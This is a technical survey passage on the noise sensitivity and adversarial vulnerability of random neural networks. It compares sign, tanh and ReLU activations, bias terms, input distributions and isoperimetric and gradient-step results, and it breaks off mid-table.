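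Tanh networks can be in either phase, depending on the variances. The mix of activations in a random network can also change its phase. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) studies networks in which some neurons use tanh and the rest use Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Small differences shrink when tanh dominates and grow once the share of Swish neurons passes a critical value.

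Sign networks do not have this freedom. Rescaling the weights of a sign neuron without a bias term doesn't change its output, and Blumenfeld and colleagues show that $\chi_1$ is infinite for every choice of weight and bias variance. Random ReLU networks cannot amplify small differences in angle at any variance, because $F'(1)$ never exceeds 1. In this respect, sign networks are on the chaotic side of the edge of chaos, while ReLU networks are on the ordered side or, without bias terms, exactly on the edge.

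A chaotic tanh network comes closer to the sign model. With very large weights, most of its neurons saturate near $+1$ or $-1$, and $\chi_1$ grows roughly in proportion to $\sigma_w$. A small difference then grows by a constant factor per layer, so a single flip among $n$ bits takes on the order of $\log n$ layers to spread through the network. Deep random networks can therefore be highly sensitive without a true jump in the activation, but they then need unusually large weights and more depth.

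Poole and colleagues saw chaos as a strength. In the chaotic phase, the network stretches nearly identical inputs apart, so a simple curve of inputs becomes more tangled with each layer. This stretching lets the network compute functions that no shallow network can compute efficiently.

### Which random networks can learn

A practical network must have started from weights that training could improve. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, asked which random networks meet this condition. They showed that the overlap approaches its limit exponentially and defined a depth scale $\xi$ as the number of layers over which the remaining distance to the limit falls by a factor of $e$. Beyond a few depth scales, one can no longer tell from the outputs how similar two inputs were.

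The derivatives used in training shrink exponentially as they pass back through an ordered network and grow exponentially in a chaotic one. The overlap and the derivatives both survive many layers only near $\chi_1 = 1$.

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the idea by training tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and a range of weight variances on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks learned when their depth was at most about $6\xi$ and failed when it was much greater. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the length of training or the training algorithm.

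For sign networks without bias terms, $\xi$ is 2.2, so the same rule would allow about 13 layers. Blumenfeld and colleagues extended the theory to staircase activations with $N$ levels, of which sign is the case $N=2$. Because the derivative of a staircase is zero almost everywhere, they trained these networks with a substitute derivative. On MNIST, the depth limit again followed the depth scale. With the best choice of weights, their fitted formula for large $N$ is

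$$\xi \approx \tfrac12 (N+1)^{1.82},$$

or about 87 layers for 16 levels and 12,000 for 256.

Every staircase activation has an infinite slope at $t=1$, even one with 256 tiny steps. Strictly speaking, every ReLU network in use has a staircase activation too, because computers store numbers with finite precision. An infinite slope alone is therefore not evidence of fragility at practical sizes. When the steps are small, it affects only inputs that are already extremely similar. Sign networks are fragile because their single step spans the whole range of the output.

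ReLU has the opposite problem, in that deep random ReLU networks make all inputs look alike. They also carry less information about which inputs were similar than tanh networks on the edge of chaos. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, trained networks of width 64 on MNIST without any of the usual aids to training. ReLU networks with He initialisation averaged 91% accuracy with 32 layers but only 49% with 96, while tanh networks on the edge of chaos reached 95% with 32 layers and 89% with 96. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, reduces the problem. With a slope chosen to suit the depth, 96-layer leaky ReLU networks reached 92.5%, not counting the 21 out of 100 whose training diverged.

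Caesar also found that the edge of chaos moves at finite width, in different directions for the typical network and the average over networks. For networks of width 64 on the infinite-width boundary, the squared distance between two nearby inputs typically shrinks by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, but its average over networks grows because a few networks stretch the distance enormously. For activations like tanh, an average over random networks can therefore poorly predict how any particular one behaves.

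These experiments weaken the case for using sign as a stand-in for ReLU. The sensitivity theorem describes very deep networks far inside the chaotic phase, and ordinary training cannot improve plain networks that start there. Binary and spiking networks are exceptions to the general preference for smoother activations, but they require special training methods.

### Residual connections and normalisation

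Most deep networks in use have features that the simple maps leave out, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that these connections change how fast the overlap approaches its limit in random networks. In an ordinary tanh network, the gap between the overlap and its limit usually shrinks exponentially with depth. In a tanh residual network, the gap shrinks more slowly, like one over a power of the depth, with an exponent between 0.36 and 0.5. In a ReLU residual network, the overlap tends to 1, and the gap shrinks like one over the square of the depth.

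The limit in the tanh case satisfies an equation containing $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin$, the map for sign, because the running total grows with depth until nearly every tanh neuron saturates and acts like a sign neuron. But after many layers, each new layer adds only a small share of the total, so the overlap changes slowly.

Residual connections reduce the effect of the jump but do not remove it. If each layer of a sign network adds its output to its input, the same overlap calculation shows that flipping one bit of a 1,000-bit input changes the final output about 23% of the time after eight layers. This is half the rate for an ordinary sign network but 12 times the rate for an ordinary ReLU network.

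Yang and Schoenholz also trained residual networks on MNIST and found that the overlap did not predict their accuracy. The growth of the derivatives predicted it for tanh networks. For ReLU networks, the predictor was the absolute distance between inputs, which depends on their lengths as well as their angle. A theory of the overlap is therefore informative about random networks but can leave out what matters for training.

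Normalisation rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a fixed range, and its effect depends on the method. Batch normalisation computes the scale from a group of inputs. According to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), it makes derivatives grow exponentially with depth in random networks, whatever the weight variance or activation. Very deep batch-normalised networks do not train without residual connections. Growing derivatives make the output respond strongly to small changes, so ReLU does not make every architecture stable. However, the growth falls sharply after a single training step.

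Layer normalisation computes the scale from the values within one layer. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) finds that combining layer normalisation with full-strength residual connections puts a random network at the edge of chaos for any initial variances. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine these two features with attention layers, which mix information between the pieces of a text. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) reports that if the residual connections around attention are too weak, the network can become so insensitive to differences in its input that all pieces of the text end up with the same representation, and it then fails to train.

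### Changing the weights instead of the input

Li and Saad compared how changes to the weights affect sign and ReLU networks. Both kinds of network had Boolean inputs and sign neurons at the output, so only the hidden activations differed. Deleting a random share $p$ of the weights in each layer and rescaling the rest multiplies the overlap by $\sqrt{1-p}$ before the activation acts on it. Replacing every weight with its sign multiplies the overlap by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.

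Their formulas give the following chances that the output changes in a network with three hidden layers and an output layer:

| Change to the weights | Sign | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 1% | 32% | 6% |
| Replace each weight by its sign | 46% | 32% |
| Delete half | 48% | 37% |

The two activations differ most when the change is small, as expected from their slopes at $t=1$. Li and Saad suggest that ReLU networks are robust because they compute simple functions, and note that these functions may approach a constant when the networks are very deep and wide.

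### Sign as the "ideal" activation

Jonasson and colleagues argue that sign is the ideal activation because an activation decides whether a neuron fires. That may be where the idea of an activation came from, but a ReLU neuron also passes on how strongly it fires, which keeps small differences small. Replacing ReLU with sign raises the effect of a single flip from 2% to 48%, which should not happen if sign were simply a cleaner version of ReLU.

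The only reason they give for people avoiding sign is that it is hard to train, and this difficulty is closely related to the fragility. The sign function gives a training algorithm no useful derivative, and its jump produces the infinite slope that makes deep random networks scramble their inputs. Substitute derivatives solve the first problem but not the second, as the short depth limit of sign networks shows. People who choose ReLU because it trains better also get an activation that amplifies small differences much less.

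The second premise therefore fails for random ReLU networks. At the depths and widths in the table, they are closer to a single neuron than to a deep sign network. In the later work, Jonasson adds bias terms to the model but keeps the sign activation, so the stronger results do not cover ReLU networks either.

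## Bias terms and the distribution of inputs

The noise sensitivity of deep random networks depends heavily on the sign activation. It might also depend on two other simplifications in the model of Jonasson and colleagues, which has no bias terms and makes every input string equally likely. Without bias terms, flipping the sign of every input to a layer flips the sign of every output, and the original proofs use this symmetry repeatedly. Uniform inputs are unrealistic because real inputs, such as handwritten digits or photographs, make up a tiny and very unusual share of all possible strings.

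### A random bias in every neuron

Jonasson gives every neuron, including the output neuron, an independent Gaussian bias with mean 0 and variance $cn$. The rest of the neuron's weighted sum has variance $n$, so at $c=1$ the bias and the rest of the sum are typically the same size. In the theorem, $c$ can vary with $n$, from $1/n$ up to any fixed constant. At $c=1/n$ the bias has variance 1, the same as a single weight's.

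A bias with variance $cn$ acts like $cn$ extra inputs that are always $+1$. These extra inputs never differ between two runs of the network, so they dilute the disagreement. If the runs differ in a fraction $x$ of the $n$ real positions, they differ in a fraction $x/(1+c)$ of all the inputs, real and imaginary. Putting this fraction into the earlier map $g$ gives

$$g_c(x) = g\!\left(\frac{x}{1+c}\right) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x}{1+c}}.$$

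Near zero the new map still behaves like a square root, so small differences still grow quickly, but they stop growing earlier. Jonasson proves that $g_c$ has exactly one fixed point $v_c$ strictly between 0 and 1, and that $v_c$ is at most 1/2. He also proves that the disagreement moves towards $v_c$ from both sides. For $c=1$ the fixed point is about 0.21. In a network of width 1,000 with this much bias, flipping one input bit changes about 1.4% of the neurons in the first layer, 5% in the second, 15% in the fourth and 20% in the eighth.

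Bias terms also break the symmetry between opposite inputs. With $c=1$, two opposite inputs produce the same output in about half the neurons of the first layer.

The theorem covers depths that grow faster than $\log\log n$ but no faster than $e^{\rho\sqrt{n}}$, for some $\rho>0$. It needs some upper limit to describe anything but constant functions, because at extreme depth the network's runs on any two inputs eventually coincide.

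### Networks that favour one label

Within this range of depths, quenched noise sensitivity survives, so for most individual networks the covariance between the outputs before and after noise goes to zero. For a fixed $c>0$, however, the annealed covariance, which also averages over the draw of the network, tends to

$$1-2v_c.$$

At $c=1$ this is about 0.58. Jonasson shows that the variation in mean output from one network to another accounts for the whole 0.58.

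Unlike a bias-free network, a biased one usually favours one label, because the biases push each neuron in the same direction whatever the input. The size of the lean follows from the fixed point. Let $q = 1-2v_c$, the overlap that two unrelated inputs settle into. The output neuron's weighted sum then has a part common to all inputs, with variance $n(q+c)$, and a part specific to the input, with variance $n(1-q)$. In a very wide and deep network, the share of inputs with label $+1$ is therefore

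$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q+c}{1-q}}\;Z\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number that the draw of the weights and biases fixes once for each network.

| Bias variance, $c$ | Fixed point $v_c$ | Annealed covariance | Share of the commoner label in the median network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 54% |
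| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.93 | over 99.9% |

At $c=1$, only about one network in ten splits the inputs more evenly than 60 to 40, and almost one in four gives more than 99% of the inputs the same label.

Low covariance therefore means that the noisy copy gets a label as if it were a newly drawn input, so noise no longer necessarily changes half of the outputs. For example, if a network labels 90% of inputs $+1$, noise changes the label of a $+1$ input 10% of the time and the label of a $-1$ input 90% of the time, so 18% of outputs change overall. The average over all networks with $c=1$ is $v_c$, or 21%.

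Whether such a network is fragile depends on $c$. At $c=10$ most networks are practically constant, so their low covariance is as uninformative as a constant function's. At $c=1$ the networks are fragile. After eight layers of width 1,000, flipping one bit changes the output 20.7% of the time, while replacing the whole input with an unrelated one changes it 21.1% of the time. If the output neuron's threshold is shifted to make the two labels equally common, a single flip changes the output about 49% of the time, compared with 48% in the bias-free network. The imbalance between the labels makes the sensitivity harder to see but does not reduce it, so the absence of bias terms does not explain why deep random sign networks are sensitive.

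### Inputs that are not random strings

For fully connected networks, the inputs also need not be uniform. Jonasson and colleagues allow any joint distribution of the original input $\omega$ and its perturbed copy $\eta$, as long as the probability that $\eta$ is equal or opposite to $\omega$ goes to zero. Under the same conditions on depth and the final function as before, the covariance of the two outputs, averaged over networks and input pairs, still goes to zero.

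The proof uses the result that, for two fixed inputs, the covariance of the outputs over the draw of the network goes to zero. When the inputs $\omega$ and $\eta$ are also random, the covariance is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of the covariances for fixed inputs, which is small. The second is the covariance between the mean outputs for $\omega$ and for $\eta$, where each mean is over all networks. The distribution of a random network's output is the same for every input, so both means are the same constant and the second term is zero.

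So the random weights supply the randomness that would otherwise have to come from the inputs. With fixed weights, the effect of noise depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the inputs are uniform, 1% noise changes the majority of about 10,000 bits only about 6% of the time. But if every input has 5,001 bits of one sign and 5,000 of the other, the same noise changes the majority almost half the time, because it easily overturns a lead of 1. A neuron with random weights flips with probability $g(v)$ on both kinds of input.

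The inputs could therefore be handwritten digits with each pixel reduced to one bit. The perturbation could be a smudge, a shift by one pixel, or the replacement of the digit by a different one. In a sufficiently deep random sign network, all of these changes have the same effect, because the network maps any two different inputs to unrelated outputs, as a hash function does.

This generality is impressive, but it also suggests that the theorem has little to do with what makes a picture look like a car. The random network has no counterpart to the similarity that a trained classifier is supposed to capture.

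### A condition on the perturbation

The result for arbitrary distributions in the 2023 paper is annealed. To get from there to most individual networks, Jonasson requires that

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(h(\omega), h(\eta)\big) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every Boolean function } h.$$

There must be no yes-or-no question whose answers for the original and the perturbed input tend to disagree. Otherwise, positive covariances in some networks could cancel negative ones in others when averaged. In the version with bias terms, the perturbed input may even be the exact opposite of the original, as long as the two are almost never equal.

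Uniform inputs with independent bit flips meet the condition. Flipping one random bit does not, because it always changes the parity of the string. Flipping a random bit twice, with a fresh choice each time, does meet the condition. The second flip undoes the first with probability only $1/n$, so the input nearly always changes, as the theorem also requires. This is an instance of one of Jonasson's examples, in which $\omega$ and $\eta$ are two steps apart in a reversible Markov chain, one that looks the same run forwards or backwards. Another of the examples, which uses consecutive states of a "lazy" chain, is less useful. A lazy chain, as usually defined, stays where it is at least half the time, so the perturbed input is too often identical to the original.

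With real data the condition is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose $\omega$ is a clean image of a digit and $\eta$ is the same image with random specks. Some Boolean function detects the specks and gives the correct output for "is this digit even?" on clean images and the wrong output on specked ones. Its outputs on $\omega$ and $\eta$ always differ, so the condition fails for probably the most natural test on real images.

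Two independently specked copies of the same digit satisfy the theorem's condition. Once the digit is fixed, the two copies are independent and have the same distribution, so the covariance equals the variance of a conditional mean and cannot be negative. The theorem as stated does not cover pairs of a clean and a specked copy. Its conclusion very likely holds for them too, at least without bias terms and with varied enough data, because a deep random sign network gives nearly independent labels to any four inputs, provided no two are equal or opposite.

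### What the attacker knows

All these results assume that the input and its perturbation are drawn independently of the network. But an attacker chooses the perturbation after studying the weights, or at least after seeing some of the network's outputs, and no choice of distribution for $\omega$ and $\eta$ can represent this. The omission matters a great deal for a network that resists random noise, but hardly at all for deep random sign networks, since an attacker who tries random changes to their inputs will soon succeed.

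The theorem covers an attack designed for one random network and then tried on another, drawn independently. It implies that the attack works no better on the second network than any other change to the input. However, many of Szegedy and colleagues' altered images also fooled other trained networks, so trained networks must share weaknesses that independently drawn random networks do not.

### Results that still need uniform inputs

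The sensitivity theorem for correlated weights also holds for arbitrary distributions of input and perturbation, but Jonasson and colleagues state that their convolutional results rely on uniform inputs and independent bit flips. For filters with three equal weights and stride 1, the bound of 3.6% at 1% noise relies on the nearest pair of equal adjacent bits being very close to the centre. This is nearly always true in a uniformly random string.

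Now suppose that each bit differs from its neighbour 99% of the time, as in a very fine stripe pattern. The nearest equal pair is then about 50 places from the centre on average, and 1% noise affects at least one of the relevant bits about half the time. The same argument gives a bound of about 51% instead of 3.6%. Black-and-white versions of photographs should avoid this problem because their neighbouring pixels usually agree, but that is a property of photographs that the theorem does not establish.

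### When the space does the work

Other theorems about fragility result entirely from the uniform distribution. For example, Diochnos and colleagues proved that on uniform $n$-bit strings, an attacker who can flip on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits can defeat any classifier with a constant error rate, whether it is a neural network, a lookup table or a person.

To see why, let $E$ be the set of strings that the classifier gets wrong. With $r$ flips, the attacker succeeds on every string within distance $r$ of $E$. By the isoperimetric inequality, which Harper and Nigmatullin proved in the 1960s, the set of these strings is smallest, for a given size of $E$, when $E$ is a Hamming ball, for example all strings with at most $k$ positive bits. The attacker then succeeds on all strings with at most $k+r$ positive bits.

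The number of positive bits in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation only $\sqrt{n}/2$, so a few multiples of $\sqrt{n}$ take the ball from one end of the distribution to the other. If the original error rate is $\mu$ and $n$ is large, the error rate under attack is at least about

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{2r}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

With 10,000 bits, the ball containing 1% of all strings consists of those with at most about 4,884 positive bits. An attacker with 116 flips can reach it from any string with up to 5,000 positive bits, which covers half of all strings. With 233 flips, the attacker can reach it from 99% of strings. Any other error set of the same size is at least as easy to reach. At smaller $n$, the number of flips needed is a slightly larger multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, but $1.52\sqrt{n}$ flips always suffice to raise the error from 1% to 50%.

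Uniform distributions on other high-dimensional shapes have the same property. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), dividing a sphere, ball or solid cube into a few sizeable regions leaves most points close to a region other than their own.

The argument relies on counting strings, so a fraction of all strings equals the same fraction of the data only if the data are uniformly distributed. Images of real digits make up a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A classifier could be wrong on 1% of digits even if nearly all the other digits are far from its error set. One can try to measure whether this is possible for image data.

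### Measuring image data

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for error sets that grow as slowly as possible on real images. They drew boxes around the densest clusters of similar training images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They counted the test images within the attacker's reach of that set and compared the count with the results of the best robustly trained networks of the time.

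| Images and limit on the attack | Trained network: ordinary error | Trained network: error under attack | Error set: ordinary error | Error set: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, total Euclidean length up to 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

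On CIFAR-10, the network had 53% error under attack. The geometry of the data makes at most about 29% unavoidable, and the true figure could be lower because the search covered only one family of shapes. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that this kind of geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are fragile.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) lowered the estimate by using a better family of shapes, half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit and an ordinary error of about 5%, the estimate of the unavoidable error under attack fell from about 18% with the earlier method to below 7%.

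An extreme case shows how the unavoidable vulnerability can be so small. If a classifier is wrong exactly when one particular pixel is brighter than some threshold, an attacker who can shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range succeeds only on the few images in which that pixel is already just below the threshold. Prescott and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data with equal spread in all directions, an error set of this form is the best possible against such an attacker.

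Nobody knows how to build this classifier, because it has to be right about every other input. Both teams say they show only that a slowly growing error set exists, and that a learning algorithm may be unable to find a classifier with that error set. This possibility is serious, because *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes learning problems in which robust classifiers exist and ordinary ones are easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm can find a robust one if it belongs to the broad class that learns only from statistical averages over the data. According to the book, the geometric explanation probably does not account for practical adversarial examples by itself.

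### Where a robust classifier can exist

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier stays correct on most inputs when an attacker may move them by a distance $\epsilon$, then at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

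Robustly classified points must lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the region for their class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its boundary. Shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image leaves $0.99^{3072}$ of its volume, about 4 parts in $10^{14}$.

A robust classifier exists if the classes lie mostly in sets that are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. It assigns to each class all points within $\epsilon$ of that class's set. Small volume alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same small set.

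None of this contradicts the impossibility theorems. The theorems for continuous data typically give a bound that depends on the maximum density of a class, and the bound is strong when the density is fairly flat. When a class is packed into a tiny volume, its maximum density is enormous and the bound guarantees nothing. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because "concentration of measure" usually means nearly the opposite, that almost every point is close to every sizeable set. They argue that natural images must be packed into tiny volumes because people recognise them robustly.

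The most recent measurements support the claim that each class occupies a small part of the input space, but not the hope that robustness follows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, varying the number of pixels but not the content. As resolution rose, the volume of each class shrank exponentially relative to the space, contrary to what the impossibility theorems assume. Yet attacks needed less distortion at higher resolution to make networks of many designs fail, including some built for robustness.

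So the fragility that the geometric theorems predict appears even where their assumptions fail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the interplay of geometry and data or from the networks' architecture. An architectural explanation would resemble the sign-network theorem, in which the sensitivity comes from the network whatever the inputs are. But it would need a different mechanism, because random ReLU networks do not amplify small differences the way sign networks do.

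## Boolean inputs and continuous inputs

The sensitivity of deep random sign networks might depend on the inputs being strings of bits, even though it does not depend on how those strings are distributed. Changing a bit from +1 to −1 moves the input by 2 along one axis, which is the smallest possible change. Pixel values can change by much less, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

For the majority of 10,000 bits, a typical input has a lead of about 80, so an attacker who can only flip bits has to flip 40 of them. This moves the input a Euclidean distance of $2\sqrt{40}$, or about 12.6, while the original input has length 100. If the entries may take any real value, the attacker can instead move every entry by 0.008. This also removes the lead, but it moves the input a distance of only $0.008 \times 100 = 0.8$. The changes total 80 in both attacks, but Euclidean distance squares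 each change before adding, so many small changes produce a much smaller distance than a few large ones.

### A short step along the gradient

Random ReLU networks have the same weakness. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks without bias terms in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. The gradient at an input points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. They proved that, for any fixed input with $n$ entries and length $\sqrt{n}$, following the gradient up or down for a distance of order one (apart from a logarithmic factor) almost certainly changes the label. Like the theorem about sign networks, this holds for any distribution of inputs, because the randomness comes from the weights.

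The argument is easiest to follow for a single hidden layer, the case that Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has $k$ hidden neurons, each with a Gaussian weight vector $w_\ell$ of length about 1 and a random sign $a_\ell$. To compute its output $f(x)$, the network applies the activation $\psi$ to each neuron's weighted sum $w_\ell\cdot x$, multiplies the result by that neuron's sign $a_\ell$, adds up the $k$ products and divides the total by $\sqrt{k}$.

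1. **The output is of order one.** For an input of length $\sqrt{n}$, every weighted sum $w_\ell\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian. The output adds $k$ terms of order one with random signs, which gives a total of order $\sqrt{k}$, and then divides by $\sqrt{k}$.

2. **The gradient has length of order one.** It is the sum of the vectors $a_\ell w_\ell\,\psi'(w_\ell\cdot x)$, again divided by $\sqrt{k}$. For ReLU, its mean squared length is 1/2, the same as the mean square of the output.

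3. **The gradient hardly changes nearby.** A step of length 1 typically moves each weighted sum by only $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 inputs this is 0.01, so about 0.3% of the ReLU neurons switch on or off, and the gradient changes by about 8% of its length.

4. **A short step therefore changes the label.** The function is nearly linear around $x$, so a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ brings the output roughly to zero, and a slightly longer one reverses its sign. This length is of order one, while the input has length $\sqrt{n}$.

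Random ReLU networks and deep random sign networks are thus fragile for nearly opposite reasons. A deep sign network scrambles its input so thoroughly that almost any change to the input affects the output. A ReLU network responds almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes add up when they all push the output in the same direction. Bubeck and colleagues think their theorem confirms an older hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

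The regularity even lets a single direction work for every input. Bubeck and colleagues note that, for ReLU, the attacker can replace the gradient with the sum of the vectors $a_\ell w_\ell$, which does not depend on $x$. By the same calculation, this raises the average step needed only from 0.8 to about 1.1.

### Removing the conditions

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers did not need to shrink. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for one hidden layer, apart from a small range of widths close to $n$, and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021).

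These proofs still required an upper limit on width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that they are not. Earlier proofs had established that the function is nearly linear in every direction around the input, but this proof requires that only along the gradient. The gradient is difficult to analyze because it depends on the same weights as the function, so the proof splits the first layer's weights into a part that acts on the original input and a part that acts on perpendicular directions. The perpendicular part is independent of the neurons' values at the original input, so one can treat it as newly drawn.

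| Theorem | Activation | Hidden layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | any fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | one | less than exponential in $n$ |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | one | from about $n\log^2 n$ to $e^{n^{0.24}}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | any fixed number | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest |
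| Montanari and Wu | continuous, with mild conditions on the slope | any fixed number | any widths that grow with $n$ |

All four papers keep the depth fixed as $n$ grows. Some limit is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random ReLU network is nearly constant once its depth reaches a certain power of $n$, and a constant function has no adversarial perturbations. Montanari and Wu point out that this exception depends on the imbalance between the labels. If a very deep network assigns each label to a sizeable share of the sphere, most inputs must lie close to the boundary, although one gradient step may no longer reach it.

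### Sign networks with real inputs

Montanari and Wu's theorem requires a continuous activation, so it doesn't apply to sign networks. A sign network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show an attacker which way to change the input.

Sign networks can still have adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* contains a theorem that requires only odd activations, so it covers sign networks of any depth and width. Rotating the input does not change the distribution of a Gaussian first layer's output, so the proof can treat any fixed input as a random point on a sphere. An odd network gives each label to half of the sphere, so by isoperimetry most points are close to a point with the other label. For an input with 10,000 real coordinates and Euclidean norm 100, the stated bound puts the other label within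 a distance of 9.8 with probability 90%. The sharp isoperimetric inequality for the sphere gives a stronger bound of about 0.8 on the average distance, which is the average for a single neuron.

Neither bound gives a method of attack, but random noise alone often changes the output of a deep sign network with random weights. If two real inputs are separated by an angle $\theta$, a sign neuron with Gaussian weights gives them different outputs with probability $\theta/\pi$. The first layer therefore turns them into bit strings that differ in an expected fraction $\theta/\pi$ of their bits, and the Markov chain for Boolean inputs applies from there. If random noise moves the input by 1% of its length, an expected 0.3% of the first layer's bits change, and after eight hidden layers the output changes 47% of the time. In a random ReLU network of the same depth, this noise changes the output about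 0.3% of the time.

Boolean inputs hide part of a sign network's sensitivity to noise, rather than causing it, because they exclude every change smaller than one bit flip. In a first layer of 10,000 neurons, the neuron closest to switching has a weighted sum of about 0.0001, and moving the input by that distance in the right direction flips the neuron. The remaining layers turn this one flip into a different label nearly half of the time. If the label stays the same, an attacker can try the next closest neuron. For an input of length 100, the distance needed to change the label is about 0.0003 on average, whereas a single bit flip moves the input by 2.

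As the first layer gets wider, its nearest neuron gets closer to switching, so this distance shrinks towards zero. This fits the fractal boundary that Di Lillo and colleagues found for step activations at infinite width. In their formula for smoother activations, the expected size of the boundary is proportional to $\kappa'(1)^{L/2}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\kappa'(1)$ is the slope of the overlap map at 1. ReLU has slope 1, so depth does not change the expected size. For a tanh network with slope 2, the expected size is 32 times as large after ten layers. The typical gradient is also 32 times as long, which brings the boundary correspondingly closer.

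### Thirteen flips or a distance of 0.8

For random ReLU networks without bias terms, one can calculate the continuous distance almost exactly. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient's direction is uniformly random, whatever its length. The network's output equals the inner product of the gradient and the input, so the ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is the length of the input's component in a random direction. For an input of length $\sqrt{n}$, this component is approximately a standard Gaussian, and its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$. This average does not depend on the depth or the number of inputs, as long as the layers are wide enough for the function to be nearly linear.

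With 10,000 bits, the nearest string with the other label is about 13 bit flips away, according to a 2018 theorem by De Palma and colleagues. That is a Euclidean distance of about 7.3, nine times as far as an attacker has to move an input that can vary continuously.

A flip changes the output much less than a step of the same length along the gradient, because it uses only one component of the gradient. If the network is scaled so that the gradient has length 1, moving a distance of 2 along the gradient changes the output by 2. But the largest of the gradient's 10,000 components is about 0.04, so even the best single flip, which also has length 2, changes the output by about 0.08. The output is typically 0.8 away from zero, so the attacker needs about a dozen flips.

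The table compares several ways to change the label of a random ReLU network with 10,000 inputs. The last row assumes that the average of $0.33n$ random flips, measured in networks with two hidden layers, also holds at this size.

| Change to the input | Largest change to one entry | Euclidean distance (input length 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, any real values | about 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Chosen, all entries by the same amount | 0.01 | 1.0 |
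| Chosen, about 13 bit flips | 2 | 7.3 |
| Random, about 3,300 bit flips | 2 | 115 |

The second row is the closest to common attacks on images, which limit how much each pixel's value may change. On a scale from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 3% of the range, about six times the shift needed.

An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few entries. Daniely and Schacham warn that the altered entries may then lie far outside the range of legitimate inputs. For a single Gaussian neuron with 10,000 inputs, the best change to one entry moves it by about 20, which would turn a +1 into about −19. Boolean inputs prevent this as well, since no entry can move by more than 2. With Boolean inputs, the attacker must therefore make a moderate number of large changes, instead of the huge number of tiny ones used in the most efficient Euclidean attack.

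De Palma and colleagues suggested in 2018 that their theorems might extend to real inputs on a sphere if one replaces the Hamming distance with the squared Euclidean distance. This replacement gives the right scaling for random changes, but it puts the nearest input with the other label at a Euclidean distance of order $(n/\ln n)^{1/4}$, when the correct distance is of order one. Their proof counts the candidate strings within a few flips of the input. Real inputs offer far more candidates, because the number of distinguishable directions is exponential in $n$, so the nearest input with the other label is much closer.

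### Guarantees for the same networks

Despite all these attacks, it is possible to prove that random networks are robust. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, did so for infinitely wide networks with any mixture of fully connected layers, convolutions, pooling and residual connections. They consider inputs whose entries are of order one and show that, with high probability, any change that alters the label must have at least the following size, up to logarithmic factors:

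| How to measure the change | Minimum size | Size of the input itself |
|---|---|---|
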